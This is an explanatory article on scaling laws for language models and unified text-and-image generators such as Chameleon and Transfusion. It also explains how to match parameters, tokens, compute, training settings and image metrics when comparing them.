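# Scaling laws for models that generate both text and images, and how fair comparisons between them are designed

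## Scaling laws and how one transformer learns to generate both text and images

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that predicts how a neural network's error falls as the network, its training data and its training computation grow. To find one, researchers train many small models, record their errors and fit a curve. They first did this for language models, which continue a text by predicting what comes next. AI developers use the fitted curves to choose the size of a large model before paying to train it. Almost all language models are transformers, neural networks that process a sequence of items and let each item draw on information from others in the sequence.

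A transformer can also generate images, and a unified model generates both text and images with one set of parameters. Many other multimodal models take images as input but output only text. Scaling laws for text may not carry over to unified models, because images and text differ in structure and are usually learned with different training methods. The two kinds of data also share limited parameters and computation, so improving the model on one could make it worse on the other.

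### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

Scaling laws relate a model's error to its number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the training compute C. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. A token is one item in a sequence. In text it is a word or part of a word, and in images it is a code or vector that stands for a small patch of the picture. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication.

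Training compute is approximately C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, which makes the prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how to correct each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to six per parameter per token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared this approximation with a detailed count for transformers of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found a gap of at most 10 per cent.

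The error itself goes by the name of loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens:

L = average of −log P(next token | preceding tokens)

A model that gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.30 on that token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss on text held out from training, so lower is better. An average loss of 2.30 gives a perplexity of 10, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if both models split text into tokens in the same way and are tested on the same text.

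### The Chinchilla formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, trained more than 400 language models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. The smallest had 70 million parameters and the largest over 16 billion. They then fitted one formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the error that even an ideal predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, a tenfold increase in parameters divides the size penalty by about 2.2, and a tenfold increase in tokens divides the training penalty by about 1.9.

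Two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, illustrate the formula. Gopher is four times as large, but training the two models took nearly the same compute because Chinchilla was trained on almost five times as many tokens.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
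| Irreducible loss E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size penalty A/N^0.34 | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Training penalty B/D^0.28 | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Predicted perplexity | 7.3 | 6.9 |

Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower its loss by about 0.03, while its shorter training raises it by about 0.09. Gopher's measured perplexity on WikiText-103, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, is also higher, at 7.75 against Chinchilla's 7.16. The measured values need not match the formula's predictions, because the formula describes loss on DeepMind's own training mixture. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that Chinchilla was trained on so much more data that some test text may have leaked into its training.

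*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original measurements and found that the published constants fit them poorly. The broader conclusion, that model size and data should grow at similar rates, has held up better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it has been reproduced and is robust to sizeable perturbations. It is reasonable to trust the shape of the formula and treat its exact numbers as an illustration.

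### Compute-optimal training

A developer usually knows the compute budget in advance and must decide how to spend it. Training is compute-optimal when N and D give the lowest possible loss for a given C. Power laws describe the best choices:

N_opt ∝ C^a and D_opt ∝ C^b

Because C is proportional to the product of N and D, the exponents must satisfy a + b = 1. An a of 0.5 means that model size and token count should grow at the same rate. A larger a favours bigger models over longer training.

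The exponents follow from the loss formula. At a fixed budget, increasing N requires decreasing D, so the size penalty shrinks while the training penalty grows. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, which happens when α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β. Combining this condition with C = 6ND gives a = β/(α + β) and b = α/(α + β). The constants above give a = 0.45 and b = 0.55, while Hoffmann and colleagues report 0.46 and 0.54, presumably from unrounded values. By the same formula, the best model for Gopher's budget has 40 billion parameters, so even Chinchilla is somewhat too large.

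Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponents in two further ways. In the first, they trained each model size for several durations, recorded the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute, and obtained a = 0.50. In the second, an IsoFLOP sweep, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to the losses and took the size at its minimum as the best, which gave a = 0.49.

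In 2020, an influential study by Kaplan and colleagues estimated a at 0.73. Under that estimate, a model trained with ten times the budget should be about 5.5 times larger and see only 1.8 times as many tokens, whereas under equal growth both would increase about 3.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues trace the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, the size of the corrections that training makes at each step. A good schedule lowers this rate towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all models, so a loss recorded partway through a run was higher than a properly scheduled short run would have reached, which made short training look worse than it was. Most of their models were also much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues.

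This work produced the rule of thumb that a compute-optimal language model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the rule only minimises training loss at a fixed training budget. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter. Exceeding the rule's ratio can still be sensible, because a smaller model costs less to run.

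### Why perplexity does not follow a straight line

If N and D always take their best values, the loss depends on compute alone. Both penalties then shrink at the same rate, and the formula reduces to

L(C) = E + A·C^−α

where A and α are new constants, not those of the two-variable formula. With the Chinchilla values the new exponent is αβ/(α + β), or about 0.15.

A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Here only the reducible loss, L − E, follows a power law in compute, so only it gives a straight line. The natural logarithm of perplexity is the full loss, so a plot of log perplexity against log compute follows E + A·C^−α, which falls steeply at first and then flattens towards E.

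Under the Chinchilla constants, the best achievable perplexity at a budget of 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs is about 10.8. A hundred times more compute lowers it by 30 per cent, to 7.6, but the next factor of one hundred lowers it by only 16 per cent, to 6.4. A straight line through the first two points would have predicted 5.4, which is the perplexity of an ideal predictor with unlimited size and data. A straight line can therefore summarise a narrow range of budgets but forecasts poorly beyond it.

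### Chameleon: images as discrete tokens

An image of 256 × 256 pixels contains almost 200,000 numbers, far too many for a transformer to process one by one with a reasonable amount of computation. Most systems therefore begin with an image autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress an image and then reproduce it. The encoder compresses the image into a small grid of vectors, and the decoder rebuilds the pixels from that grid. In *Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the encoder turns a 256 × 256 image into a 32 × 32 grid, with about one twenty-fourth as many numbers as the original. Each position in the grid holds eight numbers and covers a patch of 8 × 8 pixels. The transformer learns to produce these grids, and the decoder turns them into pictures.

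Chameleon, which Meta presented in 2024, turns images into discrete tokens like those used for text. In a quantisation step, its autoencoder replaces every vector in the grid with the number of the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The transformer predicts these numbers one after another, exactly as it predicts words, and a single cross-entropy loss covers the whole sequence. Language modelling methods, including scaling laws, therefore apply without change.

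Converting image patches to discrete codes loses information. The codebook that Zhou and colleagues used to rebuild Chameleon's method has 16,384 entries, so each code can carry at most 14 bits. Two slightly different patches may be assigned the same code. The transformer then cannot distinguish them, and the decoder can reconstruct each patch only from the shared code and the codes around it. Fine texture and small lettering are especially likely to be lost. Scaling up the transformer cannot recover this detail, because it is lost before the image reaches the transformer.

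Continuous vectors avoid the quantisation step, but the autoencoder still discards detail when it compresses the picture. Zhou and colleagues describe their approach as having "no information loss", which is fair as a comparison with discrete codes but too strong for the whole pipeline.

### Transfusion: predicting words and removing noise

Transfusion, also from Meta, keeps the next-token loss for text and trains on images with diffusion. Diffusion teaches a model to reverse the gradual addition of noise. Training takes the clean image vectors x₀, draws random noise ε and a time step t, and mixes them:

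x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly one to nearly zero as t grows, so a late step leaves almost nothing but noise. The model receives the noisy vectors x_t, the step t and the context c, such as a caption, and must estimate the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that estimate:

L_DDPM = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

Zhou and colleagues place text and images in one sequence. Text enters as ordinary tokens. An image enters as a run of continuous patches, 256 of them in the standard configuration, between two special markers that open and close it. Nearly all parameters belong to one transformer that processes both. Only thin layers at the edges are specific to text or to images. The total loss is

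L = L_LM + λ · L_DDPM

where L_LM is the next-token loss and λ is a weight.

A log probability and a squared error have no natural common scale, so λ, the weight between them, is a design choice. Zhou and colleagues set it to 5 after preliminary experiments and left further tuning to later work. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design with a weight of 3, chosen to keep training stable. Because the weight influences how strongly each kind of data shapes the shared parameters, a scaling law for text in a unified model describes that model at one value of λ, and a different value could move the curve.

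The attention mask also needs to change. A transformer uses attention to combine information from different positions, and the mask determines which positions each token can use. A language model needs a causal mask, which limits each token to what came before it, because otherwise the model could read the answer it is supposed to predict. Image patches have no natural order, and the model denoises them all at once. Transfusion therefore applies the causal mask to the sequence as a whole but lets each patch use information from every other patch in the same image. A caption that precedes the image still cannot use information from it.

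Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of the mask on a model with 0.76 billion parameters. They measured image quality by FID, a measure of the statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better). The FID was 61.3 with a purely causal mask and 20.3 with the mixed mask. The difference almost disappeared (16.8 against 16.7) when they replaced the simple input layer for patches with a small U-Net, a convolutional network that already passes information across the whole image.

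To generate a mixed document, the model writes text token by token until it produces the marker that opens an image. The program then appends a block of pure noise and runs the transformer on it 250 times, removing some of the noise in each pass. After the last pass, the program adds the closing marker, and the model resumes writing text.

Joint training adds noise to images for diffusion, so in the fifth of training pairs where the image comes before its caption, the model must predict the caption from a noisy image. When Zhou and colleagues capped the noise for these pairs at half the schedule, the 0.76-billion-parameter model's captioning score rose from 25.4 to 29.4 on CIDEr, which compares generated captions with human ones. Its other scores barely changed.

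Newer work often replaces diffusion with flow matching, a closely related method. Flow matching mixes the clean image and noise along a straight line and trains the model to predict the direction from one to the other. Tong and colleagues use it with the same kind of mask.

The choice between Chameleon's method and Transfusion's also determines what a scaling study can measure. Chameleon represents images as discrete tokens, so one kind of loss covers both text and images. Because Transfusion generates images by diffusion, perplexity exists only for its text, and researchers must track image quality through the diffusion loss or through scores of finished images. Zhou and colleagues report that Transfusion matches Chameleon with less compute on every benchmark they tried. They plot each score against compute on logarithmic axes and draw straight lines, which for perplexity are an approximation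 with the limits described above.

### Early scaling laws for images and captions

Researchers had studied scaling beyond text well before these methods existed. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers to predict the next token in images, video, mathematics problems and pairs of images and captions. The image data was about 100 million web pictures. Some models took in the raw colour values of images from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 pixels. Others used discrete codes of 64 × 64 images, as Chameleon later did at higher resolution.

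The loss followed a power law plus a constant in every domain:

| Data | Floor, in nats per token | Exponent of the loss in compute | Exponent a for the best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (from earlier work) | none found | 0.048 | 0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Images as 16 × 16 codes | 4.09 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
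| Images as 32 × 32 codes | 3.17 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Caption, then image | 1.93 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Image, then caption | 1.97 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

Henighan and colleagues interpret the floor as the entropy of the data, the part that no model could predict, and the reducible loss as the distance between the model and the true distribution. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large transformer with infinite data would model the distribution perfectly. It fits the results for 8 × 8 images well, where models of about a billion parameters came within a few nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) per image of the floor.

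Larger models still learned something useful when their loss was close to the floor. Henighan and colleagues took the models trained on 32 × 32 images and retrained them to classify pictures. The classification error kept falling as a power law in model size, even where the generative loss had almost flattened. A flat loss curve is thus weak evidence that further scaling won't improve performance on downstream tasks.

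The caption experiments come closest to unified models. Each sequence held 128 caption tokens and 3,072 colour values, and the loss was 9·L_image + L_text, a weighting that had worked well in a scan of alternatives. Henighan and colleagues trained separate networks for caption-to-image and image-to-caption because models that handled both directions had performed poorly in preliminary tests. In the caption-to-image networks, the loss on image tokens fell as N^−0.16 towards a floor of 2.0, while the loss on captions fell only as N^−0.037, with no visible floor.

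Henighan and colleagues concluded from the values of a, all near 0.7, that a growing budget should go mostly into larger models whatever the data. For text, Hoffmann and colleagues overturned that advice two years later. The 0.7 for images is open to the same doubt because it rests on similar evidence. Henighan and colleagues took the lowest losses along the learning curves of many runs, which can make short training look worse than it is if the schedules do not match the run lengths. They also noticed that their trends could not all continue, since the predicted loss for a given compute would eventually drop below the loss that the corresponding amount of data allows.

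### Scaling laws for diffusion transformers

For models that generate images by diffusion and do not write text, Liang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers*, carried out an IsoFLOP sweep. They used flow matching and a plain transformer whose input was a sequence of 120 caption tokens, 256 image patches and one token for the time step. The data were 108 million image-text pairs from the web, with new captions from a vision-language model, and the image autoencoder stayed fixed. At six budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs they trained models of 2 to 15 layers and fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget. The results were

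N_opt = 0.0009 · C^0.5681

D_opt = 186.85 · C^0.4319

L = 2.3943 · C^−0.0273

FID = 2.2566 × 10⁶ · C^−0.234

Model size should therefore grow a little faster than data. The exponent of 0.57 lies between the 0.7 of Henighan and colleagues and the 0.5 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for text, and well above the 0.37 that Tong and colleagues found for images in unified models. Within this study's compute budgets, however, diffusion models should still be small and trained for a long time. At 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the formulas give about 270 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for language models, and this ratio falls only slowly as compute grows.

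Liang and colleagues tested the law by extrapolation. They trained a 958-million-parameter model at 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, 250 times their largest fitted budget, and its loss and FID came close to the predictions. The formulas predict that the loss falls from 0.74 to 0.63 over that interval and the FID from 91 to 25. This is a strong result for a fit to much smaller models. However, the optimal token count at that budget corresponds to almost 700 million image-text pairs. If the run used the same 108 million pairs, it repeated each of them about six times, unlike the single-pass training behind most of the fitted points.

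These numbers also depend on the model design and training setup. A variant that feeds in the caption through separate cross-attention layers had a steeper loss exponent (−0.0385) and a slightly lower model exponent (0.54). Changing the strength of classifier-free guidance, a setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely, changed the FID values, but the trend remained a straight line. Liang and colleagues compute FID with features from CLIP, a model that matches images to text, instead of the usual image classifier, so their values are not directly comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues. Liang and colleagues also used the same hyperparameters, including a constant learning rate, at every budget, and they acknowledge that better tuning could shift the fitted curves.

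The weakest point of their loss formula in theory is that it has no minimum above zero. Many different clean images are compatible with the same noisy input, so even a perfect model can only predict their average and will keep some squared error. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) estimates this minimum error directly and adds it to the power law. For models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters from EDM2, another diffusion family, the fitted loss is J(F) = 0.3675·F^−0.014 + 0.015, where F is the compute.

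Leaving out a floor, the irreducible part of the loss, distorts the exponent. If two thirds of a loss were irreducible, a true exponent of 0.08 would look like 0.027 on a plot of the total loss. Liang and colleagues left out the floor with no visible harm up to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, where their prediction held, but the omission becomes a problem for forecasts much further out. It also means that their exponent of 0.027 can't be compared directly with the exponents of 0.10 to 0.19 that Henighan and colleagues fitted above a floor.

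## How to match parameters, data and compute

Transfusion's image loss is a squared error and Chameleon's is a cross-entropy over codes, so they have different units and neither image loss nor total loss can rank the models. Researchers can compare the models only on tasks that both perform, which are predicting the same held-out text, captioning the same pictures, and generating pictures from the same prompts. Zhou and colleagues measure text perplexity on 20 million tokens from Wikipedia and from C4, a corpus of web text. They score captions with CIDEr, and images with FID and the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The captions and prompts come from MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs with human descriptions.

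Losses can be incomparable even between similar models. Tong and colleagues point out that flow-matching losses differ greatly in magnitude between image encoders, so a diffusion loss can rank only models that share an encoder. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026), the vision and audio losses include the text tokens in the validation samples, so a lower vision loss may come partly from better prediction of captions.

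Bethune, Turrisi and colleagues (2026), in *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models*, avoid separate units for text, images and audio by turning all three into discrete tokens. Their models are trained by masked diffusion, which hides randomly chosen tokens and has the model predict them from the context on both sides. The loss is in nats, but it is only an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, and different ways of hiding or corrupting tokens give different bounds. Its exponential therefore can't be compared with the perplexity of an autoregressive model.

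Models can be compared by their scores on outputs they both produce, but the comparison is fair only if they also had the same resources. Parameters (N), data (D) and compute (C) can each have the same reported value for both models and still differ in practice.

### Parameters

Zhou and colleagues gave Transfusion and the Chameleon baseline the same number of layers, width and number of attention heads at each of five sizes. The models differ in Transfusion's layers for image patches, which can be simple linear layers or U-Net blocks. The U-Net blocks have 0.27 billion parameters at every transformer size, so they make up a much larger share of the parameters in the smallest model than in the largest.

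| Transformer parameters | Added by linear layers | Added by U-Net | FID, linear | FID, U-Net | CIDEr, linear | CIDEr, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 billion | 0.5% | 106.1% | 37.6 | 18.8 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 0.37 billion | 0.4% | 71.3% | 21.5 | 18.1 | 11.1 | 21.1 |
| 0.76 billion | 0.4% | 35.5% | 20.3 | 16.7 | 16.0 | 25.4 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.4% | 19.3% | 19.4 | 16.6 | 19.1 | 28.1 |
| 7 billion | 0.3% | 3.8% | 18.6 | 16.0 | 27.2 | 33.7 |

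The smallest U-Net model has 0.33 billion parameters, twice its labeled size. The extra parameters do not explain the whole gain, because this model still has a better FID than the linear model with 0.37 billion. The U-Net's advantage also persists at 7 billion parameters, where the U-Net adds almost nothing to the model's size. Zhou and colleagues used the linear layers for the comparison with Chameleon, partly to limit the number of parameters.

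Discrete image tokens also add parameters, because every code needs an entry in the model's vocabulary. A model with separate input and output tables stores two vectors per code. For 16,384 codes, this adds about 25 million parameters at the smallest width above (768), or 16 per cent of the model, and about 134 million at the largest (4,096), or 2 per cent. Models with and without discrete image tokens therefore differ in size even when their layer counts and widths match, though the relative difference shrinks with scale.

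Some papers leave the vocabulary tables out of the parameter count N. Bethune and colleagues use a vocabulary of 117,698 entries, and the tables account for 240 million of the 320 million parameters in one of their models. Their fit therefore uses N = 80 million for that model. Using this value in a law fitted to total parameters would understate the model's size by a factor of four.

Counts of parameters, data and compute often leave out frozen networks too. Transfusion relies on an image autoencoder with 86 million parameters, but Zhou and colleagues trained the baseline's autoencoder with the same data, compute and architecture apart from the quantisation step, so the omission is harmless when comparing those two models. It matters more when only one model uses a strong pretrained network. Tong and colleagues train their transformer from scratch, but by default it processes images through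 SigLIP 2 So400M, a frozen encoder pretrained on pairs of images and text. This encoder has roughly 400 million parameters, about a quarter of the 1.5 billion that process each token in the transformer, and the data and compute used to train it are also missing from D and C. The uncounted part can be larger than the counted part. In the text-to-image system Imagen, 2.6 billion parameters generate the image, and the frozen text encoder has another 4.7 billion.

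Split feed-forward layers give text and image tokens separate weights inside a shared transformer, so the model has more parameters than any one token uses. Tong and colleagues use them in a model with 2.3 billion parameters, of which each token passes through 1.5 billion, so its compute per token equals that of an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model. Splitting the layers lowered text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 with no extra compute per token. When memory is the constraint, the fair comparison is with an ordinary 2.3-billion-parameter model.

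The gap can grow much wider in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small feed-forward networks. Tong and colleagues built a series of these models with nearly equal active parameters, between 1.50 and 1.53 billion, while the total rises from 2.3 to 51.5 billion. The largest model therefore has 22 times as many weights to store as the smallest.

### Tokens and images

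Text tokens are roughly comparable across studies, but image tokens aren't, because the designer chooses how many of them make up a picture. The 32 × 32 grid from Transfusion's autoencoder can enter the transformer as 1,024 single positions, or as 256, 64 or 16 larger patches. Zhou and colleagues trained most of their models on 0.5 trillion tokens, half from a text corpus and half from 380 million captioned images. The table shows how many images the captioned-image half contains at each patch size, alongside the scores of the 0.76-billion-parameter model.

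| Elements per image | Images in 0.25 trillion tokens | Passes over 380 million images | Passes if captions take 30 tokens | C4 perplexity, linear / U-Net | FID, linear / U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 244 million | 0.6 | 0.6 | 10.3 / – | 21.0 / – |
| 256 | 977 million | 2.6 | 2.3 | 10.4 / 10.3 | 20.3 / 16.7 |
| 64 | 3.9 billion | 10.3 | 7.0 | 10.9 / 10.7 | 25.6 / 16.0 |
| 16 | 15.6 billion | 41.1 | 14.3 | 11.7 / 11.4 | 43.5 / 16.1 |

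In their largest run, Zhou and colleagues fitted about 3.5 billion image-caption pairs into a trillion tokens at 256 patches per image, which leaves an estimated 30 tokens per caption. At 16 patches per image, a caption of that length takes more tokens than the image, so the "image" half of the data is mostly text.

With the same number of tokens and the same transformer, a model with the coarsest patches trains on many times more images but uses far less compute on each. The U-Net models maintain their image quality, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the greater number of images and noise samples seen in training, but the linear models do not. Text perplexity worsens in both cases, even though the text corpus and the number of text tokens stay the same. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model must devote more of its parameters to images when each image is represented by fewer tokens.

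The choice also affects the comparison with Chameleon. Chameleon's autoencoder has the same architecture as Transfusion's, which implies 1,024 codes per image, while Transfusion used 256 patches. With equal token budgets, Transfusion would have trained on four times as many images. With equal numbers of images, Chameleon would have used four times as much compute on images. Either choice is defensible, but the first compares the models' performance for the same number of tokens and the second for the same number of images.

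Tong and colleagues use 256 tokens per image for every encoder they test. For the two encoders that output 1,024 tokens, they merge each 2 × 2 block into one token with four times as many numbers. The match is still incomplete, because those two encoders read images of 256 × 256 pixels and the others read 224 × 224.

Repeating an image gives a diffusion model such as Transfusion a new training problem each time, because training draws new noise and a new time step. A discrete model trains on exactly the same codes again, at most with the caption in a different place, because Zhou and colleagues crop each image the same way every time. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* separates the effect of repetition from that of volume. In some runs, 5 to 25 billion of the 100 billion tokens are image tokens, all of them unique. In others, 5 billion unique image tokens appear one to five times,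 which gives the same totals with less information.

Bethune and colleagues tested a technique that trains on two complementary maskings of each example, which doubles the compute per example. To control for this repetition and match compute, they let the ordinary model make two passes over the data and the modified model one. The modified model's FID on CC12M, a public set of captioned web images, was 21.0, against 26.8 for the ordinary model.

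The ratio of text to images needs the same care. Bethune and colleagues drew a third of their training sequences from text, a third from image-text pairs and a third from audio-text pairs. The text sequences were full but the others often were not, so their largest model was trained on 3.4 trillion text tokens out of 6.4 trillion in all. Their batch sizes and step counts imply about 10 trillion positions, more than a third of them padding, the filler that brings short sequences up to a common length. A plain implementation uses compute on padding too. In 15 smaller runs with different mixing ratios, the loss on each kind of data depended on its own share and hardly at all on how the rest was split between the other two. At that scale, an unequal ratio would favour whichever kind of data had the larger share.

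A caption placed before its image trains the model to generate the image, and a caption placed after it trains the model to describe the image. Zhou and colleagues put the caption first 80 per cent of the time because they expected image generation to need more data. Tong and colleagues use different datasets for the two tasks. A model trained mostly with the image first would have the same number of parameters and use the same amount of data and compute, but it would probably be better at captioning and worse at generating images.

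### Compute

The formula C = 6ND leaves out the compute used by attention, which grows with sequence length. The usual estimate is that attention adds 12 × layers × width × length operations per training token. At 7 billion parameters, for an image with a 30-token caption, this is 1 per cent of 6N if the image takes 256 patches and 4 per cent if it takes 1,024 codes. At 0.16 billion parameters, the figures are 4 and 16 per cent. Zhou and colleagues deliberately leave out attention compute, because including it would have made Transfusion, with its shorter image sequences, appear to need even less compute.

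A large vocabulary also makes the formula inaccurate when N excludes the embedding tables. Looking up an input vector takes almost no compute, but scoring every possible output token uses the whole output table. In the 320-million-parameter model of Bethune and colleagues, that table has about 120 million parameters and the transformer blocks have 80 million. The compute per token can therefore reach 2.5 times 6N. Bethune and colleagues include the compute for output scoring in C and find that 6N becomes a good approximation for larger models. They leave out the compute used by the networks that turn images and audio into tokens.

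Training compute is also a poor guide to the compute needed to use a model. Transfusion makes an image by processing 256 patches 250 times, or 64,000 patch evaluations, while a discrete model produces 1,024 codes with one evaluation each. Two models with equal training budgets could thus differ about sixtyfold in the work needed per image. The gap depends heavily on the settings. With the 25 denoising steps that Tong and colleagues use, the diffusion model needs 6,400 evaluations, and larger patches would reduce that number further.

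"Equal compute" has two meanings once text and images share a model. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, set out the distinction for models that read images but write only text. If r is the number of multimodal tokens per text token, then

C_text = 6N·D_text, C_mm = 6N·D_mm, and C_total = (1 + r)·C_text

A unified model trained on equal parts of text and images has r = 1. It trains on half as much text as a text-only model with the same total compute, and uses twice the compute of a text-only model trained on the same text.

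Wu and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters on up to 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens. For each data mixture, they fitted text loss against text compute, then used the fits to estimate how much text compute the mixture would need to match the text loss of a text-only model.

| Multimodal tokens per text token, r | Text compute needed | Total compute needed | Total compute if the multimodal tokens are simply added |
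|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 1.047 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | 1.098 | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 1.169 | 1.30 |

The mixtures are 5 to 10 per cent more efficient than the text-only model when only text compute is counted, but they need 5 to 17 per cent more total compute. Whether images appear to help or hurt text efficiency therefore depends on which compute is counted. The exact percentages depend on a fit that assumes the same loss floor and exponent for all mixtures, and on the use of training loss instead of held-out loss. The mixtures may also need a different model size from the text-only model to reach the target.

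### Training settings and hyperparameter transfer

Two model families rarely train well with identical settings. Zhou and colleagues trained Transfusion with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, but the Chameleon baseline needed 1 × 10⁻⁴ and several changes to the architecture, such as extra normalisation layers, to train stably. In a 0.76-billion-parameter model trained on text alone, the architecture changes worsened C4 perplexity from 10.1 to 11.0. Comparing the two recipes with these changes included is fair to a developer who must choose one today, but it overstates what diffusion itself contributes.

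The weight between the text loss and the image loss can also tilt a comparison while staying nominally constant. If one encoder leads to a larger flow-matching loss than another, the same weight of 3 puts more pressure on images. Tong and colleagues tried to remove this effect by rescaling both losses at each step to a common running average:

w_flow = c / L_flow and w_LM = c / L_LM

Here c is a moving average of αL_flow + (1 − α)L_LM, and α sets the emphasis on images. With this change, the score on DPG, a test of how closely images follow long prompts, rose for all three encoders tested. SigLIP 2 gained the most, from 0.570 to 0.612, but its text perplexity also rose, from 15.06 to 15.36. Its perplexity was slightly lower than that of the older SD-VAE encoder before the change and about equal afterwards (15.36 against 15.35). Because this ranking depends on the loss weight, it is weak evidence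 about the encoders.

Training settings also need to change with scale, since the best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. If a model family's settings are tuned at only one end of the size range, models at the other end will perform worse than they could, which bends the family's scaling curve. A full search at every size takes too much compute, so researchers use transfer rules, which calculate the settings for a large model from the best settings of a small one.

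Bethune and colleagues ran about 2,900 trials on a 320-million-parameter model trained on 13 billion tokens, searching over five settings of the optimiser AdamW. A rule known as CompleteP rescales the result as the network gets wider and deeper. For batch size B and token count D, they use a second rule based on treating training as a random process, in which small batches give noisier corrections:

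κ = (D_base / D)^γ · (B / B_base)

learning rate = base rate × √κ, and β₁ = (base β₁)^κ

The optimiser keeps a running average of past corrections, and β₁ sets how much of it carries over at each step. If the batch becomes four times larger and nothing else changes, κ is 4, the learning rate doubles and a β₁ of 0.9 falls to 0.66. The optimiser then averages over about three steps instead of ten, because each larger batch is less noisy.

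With these adjustments, the final loss was the same at every batch size up to a critical one, above which training had too few steps. The minimum number of steps did not depend on model size and grew more slowly than the token count. For longer training runs, the best γ was 0.44, which means that a run with ten times as many tokens needs a learning rate about 0.6 times as high. Common practice corresponds to a γ of 0 or 1, both of which did worse.

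With these rules, a laboratory can choose a batch size that suits its hardware without putting one of the models at a disadvantage. Bethune and colleagues tested the rules on masked diffusion, so they would need to be tested separately on other model families.

A further search gave each type of layer its own settings. The text embeddings, for example, worked best with almost four times the base learning rate. This tuning let the small model reach the same loss with 1.81 times fewer tokens. Zhou and colleagues report a similar gap between Transfusion and Chameleon, with Transfusion matching Chameleon's text perplexity using roughly half the compute. A gap of this size between two model families is hard to interpret unless both were tuned with similar effort.

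### Guidance, image counts and random seeds

Image scores depend on how a researcher samples and counts the images. In classifier-free guidance, the model estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

ε_guided = ε_without + s · (ε_with − ε_without)

A guidance strength s of 1 has no effect, and the best value varies between models and between kinds of output. In masked diffusion models with about a billion parameters, Bethune and colleagues found the best strength was between 7 and 9 for images and between 1 and 3 for audio. Zhou and colleagues used 5 when comparing Transfusion with Chameleon, following Chameleon's practice, although they considered it too high for Transfusion. They used 3 when testing design changes to Transfusion, and tuned the strength for each benchmark in their largest run. Tong and colleagues used 3 throughout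 without tuning it. Using one value for all models favours the model whose best strength is closest to it. Tuning each model's strength on prompts not used in the evaluation, or reporting results across the whole range of strengths, is fairer.

The number of images matters because of how FID works. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features for real (r) and generated (g) images:

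FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

FID computed from a small sample is too high on average, even for a perfect generator. The network usually used to compute it gives 2,048 features, so the covariance has about two million separate entries. Five thousand images are too few to estimate these entries well, and the estimation error adds to the distance.

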